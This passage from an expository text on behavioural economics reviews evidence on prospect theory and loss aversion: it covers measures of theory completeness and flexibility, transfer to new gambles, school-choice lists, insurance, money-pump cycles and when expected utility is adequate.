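The second requirement is harder to meet. Barberis imagines an economist who wants to predict the portfolio of an investor with prospect-theory preferences. The investor might count gains and losses in her total wealth, in her shares as a whole or in each share separately. She might measure them yearly, monthly or weekly, and from zero, from the risk-free interest rate or from the return she expected. These options alone give 27 versions of the theory. Under Kőszegi and Rabin's rule, the investor measures from the expected return, but the other two choices remain open. O'Donoghue and Sprenger conclude that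 models of this kind are less portable than they look, because there is no systematic guidance on bracketing or on the reference point.

Some predictions do not depend on these choices. Nicholas Barberis and Ming Huang showed in 2008 that investors who overweight unlikely outcomes will overpay for shares that have a small chance of an enormous gain, so those shares should earn low returns on average. This holds whether investors care about total wealth or about each share, and several studies of share returns have supported the prediction. But it comes from probability weighting, the part of prospect theory that does not need a reference point.

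### How much of the predictable variation each theory captures

Two people who value the same gamble often give different answers, so a theory that considers only the gamble cannot predict every answer. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore compared theories with the best prediction anyone could make from the same information. A theory's completeness is

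(error of a naive rule − error of the theory) / (error of the naive rule − lowest achievable error).

The data came from 179 students in Zurich, who had stated the smallest certain payment they would accept instead of each of 50 two-outcome gambles. Half of the gambles involved only gains and half only losses. The naive rule predicted that students would value a gamble at its average payout. The best prediction was the average answer other students had given for the same gamble.

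| Prediction rule | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Average answer of other students | 65.58 | 100% |

Of each theory's mean squared error, 65.58 comes from differences between students that no rule of this kind can predict. Subtracting that figure and taking the square root gives the theory's typical distance from the average answer, which is about 5.8 Swiss francs for expected utility and 1.3 for prospect theory. For a single student, the typical errors are 10.0 and 8.2 francs, so prospect theory improves predictions of the average answer much more than predictions of one student's answer.

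This is strong evidence against expected utility but provides little evidence about loss aversion, because no gamble combined a gain with a loss and λ therefore played no part. The fitted value function was also almost a straight line, with powers of 1.02 for gains and 0.98 for losses, so nearly all of prospect theory's advantage came from probability weighting.

Expected utility's score of 11% depends heavily on the choice of naive rule. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, uses the midpoint between the two prizes. She treats the average payout as a theory in its own right, since it already assumes that people care about odds. For a 95% chance of 20 francs and otherwise nothing, the midpoint is 10 francs, the average payout is 19 and the students' average answer was 15.16.

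Her other change was to test theories that had not been fitted to the Zurich students. She drew parameter values from the range that earlier researchers considered plausible and averaged the errors. The table gives completeness for the 25 gambles with gains.

| Theory | Fitted to other Zurich students | Using published parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 97% | 64% |
| Disappointment aversion | 63% | 2% |
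| Expected utility | 62% | 52% |
| Average payout | 49% | 49% |

Prospect theory's lead over expected utility shrinks from 36 points to 12 when both are tested on data that were not used to fit them. Someone who has to predict the choices of a new group without first running an experiment on it should expect the smaller advantage.

### Whether prospect theory could have fitted anything

A theory with several adjustable parameters may fit well because it can fit almost any data. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) raised this possibility about the 95% figure. To test it, researchers generate random answers to the gambles and measure how closely the best-fitting version of a theory matches them. On Einsiedler's scale, a theory that can match every set of answers scores 0, and the rule furthest from them scores 1. Always guessing the midpoint scores 0.25.

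Prospect theory scores 0.14 on how much it rules out, compared with 0.34 for expected utility and 0.48 for the average payout. Its mathematical form therefore rules out very little, and most of its claims about behaviour are in the published values of its parameters. When Einsiedler includes the published values in the definition of each theory, neither expected utility nor disappointment aversion beats prospect theory on completeness or on how much it rules out.

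A version of prospect theory with only two parameters does better still by this standard. In *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026), Fudenberg, Gao and You report that it predicts answers to these gambles nearly as well as the full version and rules out substantially more. It also comes close to the predictions of large language models and of other AI systems built for tables of data. The two parameters seem to capture nearly all the regularity in people's average valuations of simple gambles.

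### New gambles and new people

The Zurich gambles were simple, and Fudenberg and colleagues noted that prospect theory might do worse on complicated ones. Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) ran what was then the largest experiment on risky choice, with almost 10,000 pairs of gambles, and trained neural networks that were each constrained to the form of a particular theory. Networks constrained to prospect theory predicted choices better than those constrained to expected utility. Networks that allowed a gamble's value to depend on the other gamble in the pair predicted choices better still, consistent with other evidence that the available alternatives affect choices.

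Flexible methods can predict poorly, though, when the gambles change. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, estimated expected utility, prospect theory and two machine-learning methods on some groups of subjects and used them to predict the valuations of others. Within a single group, the machine-learning methods were slightly better for most groups. Across groups, prospect theory's error was mostly between 1.02 and 2.62 times the lowest achievable error, compared with 1.02 to 6.42 times for a random forest, one of the machine-learning methods. The difference vanished when all the groups had faced the same gambles, so it came from unfamiliar gambles rather than unfamiliar people. A model that assumes people combine prizes and odds in some regular way can at least apply that rule to untested gambles.

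The same worry applies to Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) trained on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people it had not seen better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment. Critics, including the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, object that it does not produce its answers as people do, noting that it can recall strings of 256 digits while people manage about seven. This objection matters little for predicting choices in familiar kinds of experiment, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use Centaur to learn what people want, because good predictions alone do not distinguish a person's aims from her mistakes.

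In *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) collected 812 sets of estimates of prospect theory's parameters from 166 papers, covering 52,000 subjects in 69 countries. They left out loss aversion, which Brown and colleagues had already covered in a meta-analysis. The directions of the effects they studied are dependable across studies. A new study has a 95% chance of finding diminishing sensitivity to gains, and a 99% chance of finding that people respond too weakly to changes in probability.

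The sizes of the departures are much less predictable. A study's design, subjects, incentives and location explain about half of the variation in estimates of utility curvature, but only about a fifth of the variation in each of the two probability-weighting parameters. The best single predictor of the estimates is the measurement method. For example, lists of choices give less curvature than single choices between two gambles. Imai and colleagues caution that studies with different methods also differ in other ways, so the method may not be the cause. If it is, the parameters economists take from published experiments and apply to insurance or pensions partly reflect how the experimenters presented the choices.

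Individuals are harder to predict than groups. Einsiedler found that expected utility and disappointment aversion predicted a given respondent's answers less accurately than a rule that used no information about the person. Similarly, the loss-aversion coefficient λ, measured with coin tosses, hardly predicted how the San Diego students responded to an uncertain wage.

### How the wrong model misreads wants

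An economist who only predicts choices can correct a bad model when its predictions fail, but one who infers wants from choices may never notice the error, because nothing in the data contradicts her conclusion.

For example, many cities assign school places with a procedure called deferred acceptance. Each applicant ranks schools, and the procedure tries her at the first school on her list, then at the second if the first turns her down, and so on. Listing a competitive school first never reduces her chance of a place at the second, so under the standard account she should rank schools in the order she likes them, and an observer can read her tastes from the list. Yet some applicants leave out or demote schools they would rather attend. Bnaya Dreyfuss, Ori Heffetz and Rabin argued in 2022 that loss aversion relative to expectations may help to explain why.

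Suppose school A is worth 100 to an applicant and school B is worth 80. She is certain of a place at B if she wants one and has a 10% chance of a place at A. The result comes months later, so the committed version of the Kőszegi–Rabin model fits, with η = 1 and λ = 3. Listing A first gives her an average consumption utility of 82. But she will probably go to B having had some hope of A, and the gains and losses from comparing the two lower her utility by 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 20 = 3.6.

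| Chance of a place at A | Utility if she lists A first | Utility if she lists B first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.4 | 80 |
| 40% | 78.4 | 80 |
| 60% | 82.4 | 80 |
| 90% | 94.4 | 80 |

The applicant lists school A first only if her chance of getting in is above 50%. Two applicants with identical tastes therefore submit opposite lists if one has a 10% chance and the other has a 60% chance. An observer who trusts the lists concludes that the applicant with the 10% chance prefers B. If chances depend on grades or neighbourhood, a city could wrongly conclude that children with poor prospects are not interested in its best schools.

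This example treats the schools as better and worse versions of one good, so demoting A is the same odd behaviour as turning down a free extra chance of $20, and it requires a λ above 2. Schools usually differ in kind as well. If A's laboratory and B's short walk, for example, count as separate goods, she feels the loss of one and the gain of the other separately. The gain–loss penalty is then proportional to the sum of the two values, 180, instead of their difference, 20. Even with mild loss aversion, a λ of 1.5, she lists A first only if her chance of getting in is above 78%, so her list can hide her preference for A.

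The observer could correct for this if he knew her chances and her λ. It would be easier to ask her which school she would choose if both had already accepted her, because without uncertainty the Kőszegi–Rabin model predicts that she chooses what she likes best. The reason for her list may also be a mistaken belief that listing A first would make her lose the place at B, rather than loss aversion. Explaining the procedure would change her list in that case, but not if she was protecting herself from disappointment.

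Insurance choices raise the same difficulty, because loss aversion and misweighted probabilities can lead a household to buy the same policy. Levon Barseghyan and colleagues, whose work O'Donoghue and Sprenger describe, used home and car insurance choices to estimate only the combined weight that a household puts on a claim. The shape of that weight showed that probability weighting must be part of the explanation, but they could not tell whether loss aversion also played a role. The combined weight is enough to predict which deductible a household will choose next year, but not to say whether the household is better off with the policy. DellaVigna warns that studies estimating detailed models of this kind can easily overreach in their conclusions about welfare.

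### A taste or a mistake

Kőszegi and Rabin argued in several papers from 2007 onward that choices can reveal mistakes as well as preferences, if the observer assumes something about what a person could plausibly care about. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads five times in a row, and a man prefers $10 if the next toss is tails to $11 if it is heads. If he wants money and doesn't like tails for its own sake, he must mistakenly think tails has a more than 52% chance. Without the assumption, the observer could conclude only that he likes tails.

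Choosing a dominated pair of gambles is a mistake by this test, since nobody plausibly prefers less money in every outcome. *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake* (Rabin and Bazerman, 2019) gives a business example. In one meeting, an executive can have a certain profit of $70 million or an even chance of $64 million or $78 million, and she takes the gamble. In the next, she turns down an even chance of losing $6 million or making $10 million. Together, these decisions give her firm an even chance of $64 million or $78 million. Had she reversed both, it would have had an even chance of $64 million or $80 million. Each decision looks sensible, but together they give up $2 million in the good outcome without improving the bad one.

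Rabin and Bazerman go further and argue that most aversion to modest risks is a mistake by the person's own standards, because small risks mostly cancel out over a lifetime. Their best evidence is an experiment by Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler. Students could play 150 favourable gambles, which would earn them $6 on average with a one-in-300 chance of losing money overall. Only 49% accepted, and on average the students thought the chance of losing money was one in four. When Benartzi and Thaler showed the possible results in a picture, 90% accepted. People who refused out of a considered dislike of risk would not have changed their minds so readily.

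Some caution about risk is reasonable, such as insuring against a catastrophe or being wary of many risks that could all go wrong together, as when a hurricane hits every house an insurer covers. Caution may also be reasonable because losses can hurt in themselves. A driver who would worry all through her holiday about a scratched rental car may be right to buy the cover, and Kőszegi and Rabin have shown that unhappiness at bad news could explain much of people's caution without assuming they are making a mistake.

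Actual insurance prices limit how many purchases this defence can justify. In the committed version of the model with η = 1, someone who counts all of her future disappointment will pay at most λ times her expected loss. With λ at 3, she will buy a policy only if the insurer pays out at least a third of what it collects. According to Rabin and Bazerman, travel insurers pay out about 40%, sellers of extended warranties about 20% and sellers of rental-car cover about 10%. Travel insurance could therefore suit a disappointment-averse buyer, but a typical warranty would require a λ above 5, and rental-car cover a λ above 10. These are averages, and a careless driver gets better value from rental-car cover. Still, most buyers of such cover probably misjudge the odds, or worry more when buying it than they would while driving.

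Some economists have looked for a stricter test in trading cycles, as with the money pump. Alistair Munro and Robert Sugden examined such cycles for reference-dependent preferences in 2003. Whether a cycle is possible depends on the form of gain–loss utility. In the straight-line version with λ above 1, a woman whose reference point is whatever she currently owns accepts a swap only if it raises her consumption utility, so no series of swaps can bring her back to where she started.

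Diminishing sensitivity removes this protection. Suppose she owns six goods, each equally valuable to her per unit, and feels a gain of x as √x and a loss of x as −2√x. A trader offers her one unit of each of five goods for five units of the sixth. The five gains are worth 5 in total and the loss −4.47, so she accepts, even if the trader charges a small fee. The trader then makes the same offer for five units of each of the other goods in turn. After six trades she has her original holdings but has paid six fees. A person who weighs gains more than losses is even easier to exploit. With λ at 0.5, she would pay to swap a mug for an equally good pen, and then pay again to swap back.

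Hardly anyone trades in cycles like this, although many people seem to have a λ below 1 in gambles. One reason may be that the reference point does not move to the new holdings after every trade. A woman who expects to end the day with what she had that morning feels no new gain at each swap. Cycles are therefore better evidence about which combinations of reference point and gain–loss function can describe a frequent trader than about whether loss aversion is irrational.

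Whether gain–loss utility should count towards a person's welfare is unsettled. O'Donoghue and Sprenger think it natural to count it if it represents real pleasure and pain. They also see a reason for doubt, because small changes to an experiment can change whether people treat the same outcome as a gain or a loss. Projection bias is another reason, since people may overestimate how long a loss will hurt. The most defensible position is that disliking losses is a taste, whereas looking at each loss separately, misjudging its probability and overestimating how long it will hurt are mistakes, which an adviser can correct without trying to change the taste.

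The case for treating loss aversion as a taste is much weaker for a company. A manager who turns down an even chance of making $11 million or losing $10 million spares himself a possible bad year. His shareholders, who mostly own small stakes in many firms, would hardly notice the loss, and his caution costs them $500,000 on average.

### Where expected utility is good enough

Expected utility describes planned purchases at known prices well, because loss aversion does not show when there are no surprises. It also correctly predicts the direction in which most people respond to foreseeable changes in pay, as New York taxi drivers' records indicate. It is the best available guide for organisations that take many independent risks, and over modest sums it amounts to choosing the option with the highest average payout.

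The evidence is mixed for very large stakes. A single utility curve fitted the choices of game-show contestants playing for half a million dollars, but Barberis cites other studies in which prospect theory still described behaviour well. These include studies of game shows and experiments in poor countries, where an American research budget can fund large incentives. Either theory may predict choices adequately at such stakes, and the choice between them matters less than it does for small sums, because consumption utility dominates when a gamble can change someone's life.

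Expected utility misleads most when the odds are extreme. In an experiment that Barberis describes, people valued a 5% chance of $100 at $10 on average and a 90% chance at $63. A concave utility curve cannot explain the $10, because it never values a gamble above its average payout, which here is $5. Lotteries, insurance against rare losses and shares that might become the next Google all involve extreme odds. Expected utility also does badly with recent surprises, such as an unexpected cut in pay or benefits, because it ignores what the person was used to.

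The most serious error is to estimate someone's risk aversion from decisions at one scale and apply it to decisions at another. Rabin's calibration theorem implies that an adviser who fits a utility function over final wealth to a client's choice of a low insurance deductible will conclude that the client should keep almost nothing in shares.
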